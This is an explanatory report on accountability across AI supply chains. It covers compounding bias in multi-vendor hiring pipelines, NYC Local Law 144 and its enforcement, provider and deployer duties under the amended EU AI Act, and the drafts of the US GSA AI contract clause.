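Hiring is a simpler example because the arithmetic is exact. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, a hiring procedure has adverse impact if its selection rate for one group is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The employer then has to show that the procedure is job-related and necessary.

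Take an employer that screens applicants with two products from different vendors. A parser reads résumés and discards those that don't meet the basic requirements. A ranker scores the rest and passes on the best. These figures are invented, with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Pass the parser | 900 (90%) | 765 (76.5%) | 0.85 |
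| Of those, pass the ranker | 450 (50%) | 325 (42.5%) | 0.85 |
| Pass both | 450 (45%) | 325 (32.5%) | 0.72 |

Each product has a ratio of 0.85, above the minimum of 0.80, so each vendor can truthfully say that its product passes. Together, the two products have a ratio of 0.72 and fail.

This happens because the ratios multiply, and 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72. Five stages with a ratio of 0.95 would also fail, at 0.77, though few people would worry about any of them alone. For two equal stages to pass together, each needs a ratio of at least 0.894. A parser with a ratio of 0.78 fails by itself, but with a ranker that slightly favors group B, at 1.05, the pipeline passes at 0.82. Testing the products separately can therefore wrongly pass or wrongly fail a pipeline.

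The multiplication is valid only if the ranker's figures come from applicants who got through the parser. A vendor that tests its ranker on other résumés may get a ratio that doesn't apply to this pipeline.

Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that this kind of failure is built into the way companies assemble hiring systems. They base this on a review of research and regulation, not on tests of a real pipeline. They describe a system in which a parser, a ranker and the employer's chosen cutoff score each seem unbiased separately but discriminate in combination. The vendors may also define fairness differently. One might withhold race and sex from its model, while another adjusts for equal selection rates.

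They say that no single party could audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. This seems too strong for the example above. An employer that knows how many people from each group applied and how many got through can calculate the 0.72 without inspecting either product.

But the employer may not have the first of those numbers. If the parser runs on an outside job site, the employer's records may begin with the 900 and 765 people the site forwarded. An honest calculation would then give a ratio of 0.85, and the employer would conclude that it had no problem. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed control applicant data that employers need for audits but have no obligation to share it.

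An employer that discovers the 0.72 still has to decide which vendor should change its product. Raising either ratio from 0.85 to 0.95 would bring the combined ratio to 0.81. Neither vendor has failed a test, and neither has to fix a problem that appears only when its software is combined with a competitor's. The employer can't alter either model, but US discrimination law puts the main responsibility on the employer, though in *Mobley v. Workday* a job applicant sued the vendor instead. The employer can drop one of the products, which may be expensive, or loosen any cutoff it controls.

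### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, puts the whole duty on the employer. It covers software that makes hiring or promotion decisions or substantially assists with them. Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to use such a tool only if they "ensure a bias audit was done", according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. An independent auditor must do the audit every year, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024), the main study of the law, describes it as the first in the world to require companies to conduct and publish such audits for commercial products.

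The law puts no duty on vendors. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, a vendor can decline to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets, even though the employer needs the audit to use the vendor's product legally.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that neither the law nor the city's rules specify whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole decision process or some part of it. In the example above, auditing the ranker would give 0.85 and auditing the whole process would give 0.72, and both audits could be legitimate. The rules don't set a passing score. In some circumstances they allow an audit to use data from other employers' use of the tool, so the published figures may describe people who never applied to the company publishing them. Vendors can also update their products between annual audits, and the rules don't specify which updates require a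 new one.

Few employers have published anything. Six months after the law took effect, researchers at Cornell University found that 18 of the 391 employers they examined (about 5%) had complied, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law, because some may not use these tools and others may have concluded that the law doesn't apply to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies essentially decide for themselves whether they meet this definition. An employer that lets its recruiters make the final decision can probably argue that its tool isn't covered. Sharma and Molamohammadi also cite an analysis of 116 published audits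 that found widespread under-reporting, including missing demographic data and unclear methods.

The only official review is an audit that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. It concluded that the city's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025 was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but when the auditors called its 311 helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls were misrouted and never reached the department. The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

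The department accepted most of the recommendations. For example, it agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which would show it more of the software than summaries do. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to the law firm's clients, reports that the department has become more aggressive under Sam Levine, who became commissioner early that year. The department enforces many other laws, so this doesn't guarantee more attention to hiring software.

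The experience with Local Law 144 is consistent with the idea that a duty on employers fails when they can't examine the vendor's system, but the law had so many other weaknesses that it is hard to blame any one of them. An employer that expects no inspection and can decide that the law doesn't cover it has little reason to publish an audit, even if its vendor cooperates. The evidence better supports the conclusion that the city couldn't tell compliant employers from the rest, and that the law's audits, as designed, could miss a failure like the one in the table.

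### How do food, aircraft and car makers manage?

A good objection to the claim that AI supply chains make accountability impossible is that long supply chains are not new. A car contains thousands of parts from hundreds of companies, and a ready meal may have ingredients from several countries, yet we don't conclude that nobody can answer for a car crash or an outbreak of food poisoning.

Accountability across suppliers was contested in other industries too. Nike at first disavowed the sweatshop conditions in which workers made its shoes because a subcontractor ran the factories, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the Widder and Nafus study. Today's arrangements in food, aviation and cars came from decades of laws, lawsuits and disasters, and they depend on several things that AI supply chains mostly lack.

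A supplier can change a hosted AI model after a buyer has tested it, sometimes without changing its name, whereas a physical part such as a bolt stays as it was. Some buyers can avoid this by downloading a model and keeping a copy, but they may then have no supplier to turn to when it goes wrong. For similar reasons, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that policymakers should consider how a developer releases a system when they decide who should deal with its harms.

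Manufacturers can also trace what they sell. EU law requires food businesses to know who supplied them and which businesses they supplied, so investigators can trace a contaminated batch back to a farm and forward to the shops that received it. When Takata sold tens of millions of faulty airbags to many car brands, the car makers could work out which vehicles had them. An AI output rarely has anything like a batch number. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes AI supply chains as having few standards of practice and little reliable record-keeping, which creates a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly blame another.

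Shared standards can limit the total error in a finished product as well as certify its parts. Because small errors add up in assembly, engineers decide how much error the product can have and divide that amount among the suppliers. The employer in the hiring example could do the same. If it required a ratio of 0.90 from each vendor, measured on the employer's own applicants, the pipeline's combined ratio would be 0.81, which passes. Nothing about AI prevents this, but someone has to be responsible for the combined result.

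A car maker is accountable for the whole car. US regulators expect it to recall a vehicle with a defective airbag even when a supplier made the airbag. Aviation works in a similar way. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators largely blamed flight-control software that could act on a faulty reading from a single sensor. Other companies had supplied the sensors, but Boeing had to answer for the aircraft. Industries with strict safety rules also miss dangerous interactions between parts, but one company is responsible for finding them.

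Like car makers, the hospital and the employer chose the products and put them together. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recommends, roughly, that the organization using the system remain primarily responsible, while the law also recognizes each supplier's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. But a car maker is usually a large customer that can dictate specifications and inspect factories, whereas a hospital buying a model-based product is more likely to be one of thousands of customers on the vendor's standard terms.

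AI systems also differ from physical parts in a technical way that better rules may not change. Engineers can specify in advance nearly everything that matters about a brake pad because its job is narrow, but nobody can write an equally complete specification for a general-purpose model that summarizes contracts in one company and answers patients' questions in another. Different teams can build AI systems separately, but mistakes in one still affect the systems that rely on it. When System A's scores changed, the meaning of "low-risk" changed for every system that used them.

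Medicine may be a closer comparison than manufacturing. Regulators mostly approve drugs one at a time, but patients often take several, and some drugs that are safe alone are dangerous together. Hospitals manage this risk fairly well because pharmacists can look up known interactions and drug companies can't quietly change a pill's formula. A hospital could treat its AI systems similarly by running the new version of System A beside the old one for a month and comparing the alarms System C raises with each before switching. A's vendor would have to warn the hospital about the update and keep the old version available.

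## What does the EU AI Act require of providers and deployers, and where do the duties stop?

The hospital could compare the two versions of System A only with the vendor's help. The EU AI Act obliges some companies in the supply chain of a high-risk AI system to help each other, but these rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended parts of the Act and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. This section describes the amended rules.

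Under the Act, AI that serves as a safety component of a product such as a medical device, or is itself such a product, is high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. A system can also be high-risk because of its use, as listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and rating people's credit.

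In both cases, the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A program sold only for drafting emails isn't high-risk just because somebody could paste job applications into it.

### Duties on each side

Article 16 sets out the duties of providers of high-risk systems. Before release, the provider must assess the system's risks, check the training data, write technical documentation, and build in automatic logging and human oversight. It must then carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these and other requirements. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider does this check itself. After release, the provider must monitor the system and correct or withdraw it if it stops complying.

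The deployer has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, make sure that any input data it controls suits the system's purpose, and put competent people in charge of oversight. An employer must also tell its workers before it uses such a system on them.

For high-risk systems, these duties supply much of what an internal AI policy takes for granted:

| What the policy assumes | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
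|---|---|---|
| The organization knows that AI produced the output | Put its name and a CE mark on the system; register most listed uses in a database | Tell people when the system makes, or helps make, decisions about them |
| It can inspect and test the AI | Test the system; give deployers instructions that cover its accuracy and known risks | Follow the instructions and monitor performance |
| It can change or stop the output | Design the system so that a person can oversee and stop it; correct or withdraw a faulty one | Give trained people the authority to intervene; suspend use if the system seems dangerous |
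| It holds the records | Build in logging; keep technical documents for ten years | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| It is the one who answers | Prove compliance to regulators on request; report serious incidents | Report risks and serious incidents to the provider and regulators |

A deployer still sees much less than the provider does. The technical documentation is for regulators and assessment bodies, while the deployer gets the instructions for use. Each side keeps the logs it controls, so when a vendor hosts the product, most of the logs stay with the vendor. Even so, an employer would be better off than under New York's Local Law 144, which gave vendors no duties.

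### Outputs that arrive from abroad

Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used there. Recital 22, in the Act's preamble, gives the example of an EU company that hires a firm abroad to do work with a high-risk system and receives only the output. Without Article 2(1)(c), companies could avoid the Act by keeping the system in another country.

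Suppose a Dutch retailer hires a recruitment agency outside the EU, which runs the applications through a ranking system and emails back ten names. The agency is a deployer, so it must have a competent person oversee the ranking and must tell the applicants about it. The company that makes the ranking system is its provider. As the recipient, the retailer has no duty under the Act, not even to ask whether the agency used AI, although EU data protection and discrimination law still apply to it.

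That makes the rule hard to enforce. A Dutch regulator has little reason to know that the agency exists, and the only company that could easily inform the regulator has no duty to find out. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there before they put a high-risk system on the EU market, but in this example the system never enters that market.

The Act is also unclear about whether output must be intended for use in the EU, as the recital suggests, or only used there, as the article says. If a Canadian firm scores a borrower for a Canadian bank, and the bank forwards the score to its Polish subsidiary, the article's wording covers the firm but the recital's probably doesn't. Recitals help courts interpret an article but can't override it, so the broader reading is the safer assumption until a court decides.

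### How a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on all of the provider's duties in three cases. The first is when it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. The second is when it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterward. The third is when it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

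A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Schnurr connects this to older EU product-safety law, where a change is, as a rule of thumb, substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment. The changed system then counts as new and needs a new assessment. Under the older law, the company doesn't have to repeat tests on parts the change didn't affect.

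One of his examples is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyzes videos of candidates. Together these changes are probably substantial, which would make the retailer the provider. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The department might use the system for every job the company advertises, retrain it each year on recent applications, or lower the shortlist cutoff in the vendor's settings menu, which changes who gets an interview without any new code or data.

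A provider that anticipates a wide range of updates in its first assessment can make those updates later without a new assessment. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, though he accepts that this would add to the compliance burden.

### What the first provider must hand over

Once another company becomes the provider, the first provider stops being the provider of that particular system. But Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate closely with its successor. The 2026 amendments spell out what this includes, where relevant:

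- technical documentation good enough to assess whether the system complies
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

This is close to what the employer and the hospital lacked in the previous section's examples. But trade secrets and intellectual property remain protected, so the parties can still argue about how much a successor may see.

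The first provider of a system can opt out of the duty to share information under Article 25(2) by making it clear that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. This exception is reasonable, since a company that sells a writing assistant shouldn't have to prepare the paperwork for a high-risk medical system just because one customer decides to triage patients with it. But that customer still becomes the provider, with all of the duties and no right to the information it needs to carry them out.

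The Act doesn't specify how clear the notice must be, where it should appear, or whether the provider must support it with technical safeguards. Schnurr wants guidance on all three.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) may give vendors another reason to forbid high-risk uses. The guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk from the start if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A chatbot vendor that says nothing about hiring could therefore have all of the Article 16 duties. A line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the vendor's examples or marketing promoted such uses. The guidelines aren't binding, but a cautious vendor would ban high-risk uses in its terms, examples and marketing, and so avoid both the provider's duties and the duty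 to help anyone who ignores the ban.

The Act also does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. According to Schnurr, a provider that sells API access to many customers may find it impossible to monitor what they all do with it. In practice, then, the handover would begin only when the modifying company realizes that it has become the new provider and asks for it.

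### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, a law firm's copy of the relevant part of the preamble, includes suppliers who help with training, testing and software integration.

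The 2026 amendments strengthened this paragraph. In March, *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that parliamentary negotiators wanted to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to punish breaches. The final text lists AI models among the things suppliers provide. It also makes breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

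Suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source license are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. For example, the volunteers who maintain a free PDF reader don't need an agreement with the hiring-software company that uses it, but a company that releases a general-purpose model under the same kind of license does. It's unclear how the agreement requirement would work when anyone can download the model without contacting its developer.

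*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes several arrangements that fit the paragraph badly. A company that rents a model through a cloud service has a contract with the cloud company but may have none with the model's developer. A vendor whose system runs on another company's model, as Microsoft's Copilot does on OpenAI's models, may not have full information to pass on. Some systems consult a search engine or another web service while they run, and the service's owner may not know that its results feed into a high-risk system. If the service is free, it usually still isn't open source, so the exemption wouldn't cover it.

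CERRE (2025) argued that cloud and model platforms have become influential intermediaries that the Act "barely contemplates". An agreement with the cloud company may meet the Act's requirement on paper, even though the information the provider needs is one step further along the supply chain, beyond the provider's accountability horizon.

The opt-out in Article 25(2) also conflicts with Article 25(4), which has no equivalent. A vendor that has forbidden customers to turn its system into a high-risk one might still need a written agreement if someone builds it into a high-risk product anyway. Schnurr regards this as unresolved, and the July amendments didn't settle it.

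### Modifying a general-purpose model

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that people build with them. Since August 2025, providers have had to document their models and give companies that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. Developers of open-source models are exempt from these duties unless their models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers that the most capable models could spread across society.

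Many companies fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model.

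Often the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. It can then use a third of the existing threshold for classifying models. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk, where the threshold is 10²⁵, and about 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models, where it is 10²³. A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for its modification, such as documenting the data it added.

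Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. For a given model, computing rises roughly in proportion to the amount of text processed. Suppose a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and a recruitment firm fine-tunes it on 10,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times. The firm processes 30 million tokens, or 1/500,000 of the original training. It would have to process about five trillion to reach a third.

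The threshold gives small companies valuable clarity, but it doesn't measure how much a model's behavior has changed, and a little fine-tuning can change that behavior considerably. CERRE warned that fine-tuning, distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and small specialized models could soon make such thresholds a poor proxy for risk.

Article 25 can still apply to the recruitment firm if it stays below the threshold. The firm is the provider of a high-risk hiring system, though not of the model, if it sells the result for ranking applicants or uses it that way itself. This would be true even if it had done no training.

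### Four cases

Schnurr's clearest example is a company that licenses a general-purpose system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description, CVs and carefully written instructions, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the general-purpose system a new purpose, even though the underlying model is unchanged. If the company sells the tool to a retailer, the retailer is the deployer. The company needs to know how the model performs on CVs from different groups of people, and its right to that information depends on the opt-out and the contract.

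The rules are much less clear when an employer gives everyone a chat assistant and some HR staff use it to compare candidates' skills and degrees, while still ranking the candidates themselves. Reading the Act together with the draft classification guidelines, there are at least three possible answers:

- If the vendor hasn't consistently excluded high-risk uses, the assistant itself may be high-risk. The vendor is then the provider and the employer is a deployer.
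- If the vendor has excluded them, the employer may have changed the assistant's purpose. It is then the provider, with no right to the vendor's help.
- If the comparisons are too minor to count as a recruitment use, nobody has high-risk duties.

The employees do the same thing in all three situations. The Act exempts some systems on the Annex III list, such as those that only prepare material for a human assessment, unless they profile people. Comparing candidates' suitability probably comes close to profiling. The law firm Osborne Clarke advises in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. Schnurr has the opposite concern, that a low threshold could turn a great many ordinary deployers into providers. An internal AI policy can help, because the employer controls the people involved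 and can tell HR staff not to use the assistant to compare candidates.

A hiring-software vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside its product is already the provider. Whether it needs a new conformity assessment depends mainly on whether the first one anticipated the swap. The instructions for use must describe the changes the provider had planned at the first assessment, so a careful deployer might learn that a swap is possible. But Articles 25 and 26 don't entitle the deployer to advance notice of the date or to continued use of the old version. The deployer can monitor the results after the change, but that is too late for the comparison suggested for the hospital.

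In the hospital with four linked systems, the Act gives each vendor duties for its own product. Article 72 partly covers the links between products by requiring providers to monitor their systems after release and, where relevant, to analyze how they interact with other AI systems. System C's vendor designed its alarm around System A's scores, so it would struggle to argue that the interaction is irrelevant. A's vendor might also count as a supplier to C under Article 25(4), and the two would then need a written agreement, which could cover warnings about updates. Article 25(4) is less likely to help if the hospital connected the products itself and the vendors have never dealt with each other. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines extend to interconnected systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. That helps to decide whether the combination is high-risk,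 but not which company has to test it.

### What the duties leave out

Most AI outputs that cross organizational boundaries don't come from high-risk systems. Consultants' reports, newspaper features, translations and most software code are not on the Annex III list. The Act still prohibits some practices, and Article 50 requires labels on certain AI-generated content. Providers and deployers must also support AI literacy among their staff and other people who operate AI on their behalf, a phrase that could include some contractors. But the Act doesn't require a consultant to tell the client that AI was used, check the output or keep the prompts.

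Article 26 would have imposed no duties on Deloitte if it had written its report for a ministry in an EU country, because shortening a case summary and formatting citations are not high-risk uses. Asking a chatbot for book recommendations, as a freelancer might, is not one either. Lawyers who use AI to draft a brief also fall outside the high-risk list, which covers systems meant for courts but not those meant for the parties' lawyers.

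The recipient of a finished document may have no role under the Act, even if the system that produced it was high-risk. A company that receives a PDF hasn't developed, marketed or used an AI system, so it is neither provider nor deployer. Article 2(1)(c) suggests that relying on an output doesn't count as using the system, because it treats the two separately. Recital 22's outsourcing example supports this reading, since the Act's duties there fall on the foreign provider and deployer. If receiving the output made the EU company a deployer, the Act would already have covered that company, and there would have been less need for Article 2(1)(c).

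This reading weakens as the recipient gains control over the work. The AI approved for Deloitte's code analysis was to run on the Australian department's own license and cloud account. Under EU law, a client in that position might well be a deployer, because the AI runs under its authority even though a consultant types the requests. The department would have been much harder to call a deployer if Deloitte's staff had formatted the footnotes with MyAssist, the firm's own platform.

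Legal commentary supports this reading only indirectly. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a law journal article on how the Act divides duties, sorts the main actors into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, with no category for an organization that only receives the result. Schnurr's two papers are also about the companies that build, supply and run AI systems. None of the three papers argues that recipients have no duties, so they don't confirm the reading. The Court of Justice of the EU makes the final decision on what the Act means.

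The Act sensibly regulates those who make and run AI systems rather than everyone who reads an AI-written document. But a deployer owes its duties to regulators, the provider and the people affected by a decision, and hardly any to its client. The foreign recruitment agency must tell applicants that it used a high-risk system, but it doesn't have to tell the retailer that hired it.

### Dates and missing guidance

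The duties in Articles 16, 25 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for the first group and 2 August 2027 for the second.

The guidance companies would need for Article 25 is also late. In December 2025 the Commission said it would develop guidelines on value-chain responsibilities during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). It also planned separate guidelines on substantial modification. According to the draft classification guidelines from May 2026, the value-chain guidelines were still in preparation, and no draft appears to have come out by early December. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26 but sets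 no deadline.

Article 25(4) allows the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to write voluntary model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk AI systems and their suppliers. In June 2026 Schnurr still described these terms as something the office might write, and there is no sign that it has published any since.

### Was the delay justified?

The main argument for the delay is that companies couldn't know what compliance meant. A provider that follows the EU's official technical standards is presumed to comply, but the standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing the Parliament keeps up to date. In the preamble to the amendments, the EU also blamed the late creation of national authorities and warned that keeping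 the old date could raise costs significantly.

More than 110 EU-based businesses were among those that lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission's classification guidelines were due in February 2026, but it didn't publish a draft until May.

This argument is strong for Article 16, because a vendor can't easily show that its system is accurate enough when nobody has settled how to measure accuracy. It is weaker for cooperation between companies, because a vendor doesn't need a technical standard to list the failures it already knows about. But the handover is meant to help a new provider meet the Article 16 requirements, so it would have been of little use while those were on hold. Lawmakers could have started the deployer's simpler duties on time, such as telling applicants about the system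 and keeping logs. Instead, people evaluated by these systems will wait at least 16 months longer for that protection.

Schnurr sees some value in the vagueness of Article 25(4), since AI supply chains vary a lot and detailed rules would soon be out of date. He also warns that suppliers who find the duties uncertain or excessive may stop selling to providers of high-risk systems, which would do particular harm in fields like medicine. This is plausible, but he presents it as a risk, not as something that has happened. Microsoft, which supplies AI to many of these providers, is one of the CERRE members that supported his work. Vagueness also tends to favor whoever writes the contract, which is rarely the small company that needs the information.

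The delay also increases the number of systems that may never have to comply. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The European Union clarified in the amendments that this exemption covers a whole product line. If a vendor sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool to new customers without taking on the new duties.

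This gives vendors a reason to release early and then avoid improving the design. But a vendor that builds its tool on somebody else's hosted model may not be able to avoid changes for long. Once the model's developer retires that version, the vendor has to switch to another, and the switch could be the significant change that brings its tool under the Act.

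## How far can a buyer's contract carry its rules to suppliers?

The EU AI Act gives the recipient of a finished document few rights, but a client can seek more by contract. If the consultant agrees, the contract can require it to disclose AI use, keep the prompts or let the client test a tool. But a contract binds only the organizations that sign it. If the consultant rents its chatbot from a software company, and that company rents the underlying model from an AI developer, the client has a contract only with the consultant.

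### Flow-down clauses

Buyers usually extend their rules to subcontractors through a flow-down clause, a contract term that the main, or "prime", contractor must also include in its contracts with subcontractors. Those subcontractors may have to include it in their own subcontracts. The buyer normally can't sue a subcontractor for breaking the rule, because the two have no contract, but it can take action against the prime contractor, which can then pursue the subcontractor.

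US government contracts contain many clauses that contractors must pass on to their subcontractors. Since 2016, for example, a standard clause on basic cybersecurity has required contractors to pass its rules on to subcontractors whose computers may hold certain government information.

The method works only if the buyer at each step has enough bargaining power to get its supplier to sign the term. A company that orders custom machined parts usually does, but one that builds a product on a large language model (LLM) usually doesn't. *GSA's New AI Clause*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts, points out that contractors can't negotiate the model providers' API terms. If the provider won't sign, the contractor can switch to another model, promise the buyer something it can't guarantee, or turn down the work.

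In 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the federal government, publicly drafted three versions of an AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. It collected comments on the first two, so the changes show which rules suppliers resisted and which ones GSA gave up.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March. It defined a service provider as any entity that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system" without being a party to the contract, and it made the contractor responsible for every such provider's compliance. If a help-desk product used a model rented through a cloud company, the contractor would be responsible for the compliance of both the cloud company and the model's developer, even if neither had agreed to follow the rules.

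This put the contractor in the car maker's position without the car maker's power to inspect its suppliers. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, another law firm's note, similarly said that contractors would answer for providers they don't control. The draft also prohibited foreign AI components and barred the AI from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies, a rule that GSA dropped in June.

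GSA had planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large set of standing contracts from which agencies order. After heavy criticism, it extended the comment period to 3 April and postponed the clause. On 17 June it published a second draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

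Jenner & Block lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compare the two drafts in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. They report that the June draft applied only when an LLM processed government data, which included prompts, source documents and the model's responses. It excluded LLMs inside common commercial products, such as word processors, and LLMs incidental to a contract's main purpose. But it reached further in covering all the contracts that GSA administers, not just the Schedule.

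The June draft also replaced the single category of service provider with four roles, each with its own flow-down clause: LLM developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, observed that the requirements would still have to pass through the whole supply chain. Matching duties to roles makes sense, since a developer can't secure a server that somebody else runs. But companies often fill several of these roles, and a contractor would have needed several clauses for each such company, according to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026), an online summary of the proposal.

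GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its published regulation for a whole category of contracts before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and contracting officers, the officials who sign for the government, may add it to existing ones, according to Will's (2026) report for the trade news site FedScoop, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Formal rulemaking is still to come, with another round of comments, so there may be a fourth version.

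The final text of the General Services Administration's AI contract clause requires the contractor to pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley.

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any AI system the contractor provides or uses to perform the contract | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data; no coverage of contractors' internal use |
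| Who is bound | The contractor, which answers for every AI service provider | The contractor, plus suppliers in four roles through separate flow-down clauses | The contractor, plus subcontractors that do AI work involving government data |
| Disclosure | All AI systems used, within 30 days of award | All LLMs and the companies in the four roles, by a date in the contract or within 120 days of starting work | Documentation on request; a summary of the steps the system took, where it records them |
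| Notice of model changes | 30 days before a planned change; 7 days after identifying a harmful one; reasonable efforts to give early access to a new model | 30 days before a planned change; 7 days after identifying a harmful one | 7 days after identifying a harmful change; reasonable efforts to give early access to a new model |
| Buyer's right to test | Its own automated tests of the deployed system, at any time | The same; GSA must reveal its tests only if it penalizes a contractor for biased AI | Its own automated tests of the deployed system; contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools |
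| Incident reports | Within 72 hours to the contracting officer and CISA, the cybersecurity agency, then daily updates | The same | Within 72 hours to the contracting officer for a material violation of the clause |
| Evidence of compliance | Existing commercial documents, on request | Documents on request, with protection for trade secrets | Flow-down terms, subcontractors' attestations and records of due diligence |

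The most important change is to the contractor's responsibility for its providers. The March text made it responsible for whatever they did. The final text requires it to make "best efforts" to vet and oversee its subcontractors, and it can show compliance by producing signed terms, their written assurances and a file of the checks it made. It remains responsible for implementing the clause, but a contractor with a complete file has probably done what the clause requires, even if a subcontractor then breaks the rules.

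An attestation is also only the supplier's word. The Irish and British staff who complained of "blind faith in third-party compliance" raised a similar concern. GSA can check some of these assurances by testing the system, but testing its outputs won't show whether a cloud company's staff read the government's files.

### Would the clause cover a consultant's own model?

Suppose a federal agency hires a consulting firm through GSA to evaluate a job-training program. The firm's analysts load the agency's case files into an LLM on the firm's own servers, the model drafts most of the report, and the firm sends the agency a PDF.

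The March draft covered AI that a contractor was "using as part of performance" of the contract, so on a plain reading the firm would have had to name the model within 30 days. But the draft told contracting officers to put the clause in contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities", so an officer buying a program evaluation might not have thought to include it.

The June draft would probably have covered the firm too. Pullin and colleagues described a nearly identical case, a contractor that provides professional services and uses an outside LLM internally to prepare its deliverables. They thought the clause might apply if government data passed through the tool, even though the contract wasn't for AI. The firm could have argued that the LLM was incidental to the contract.

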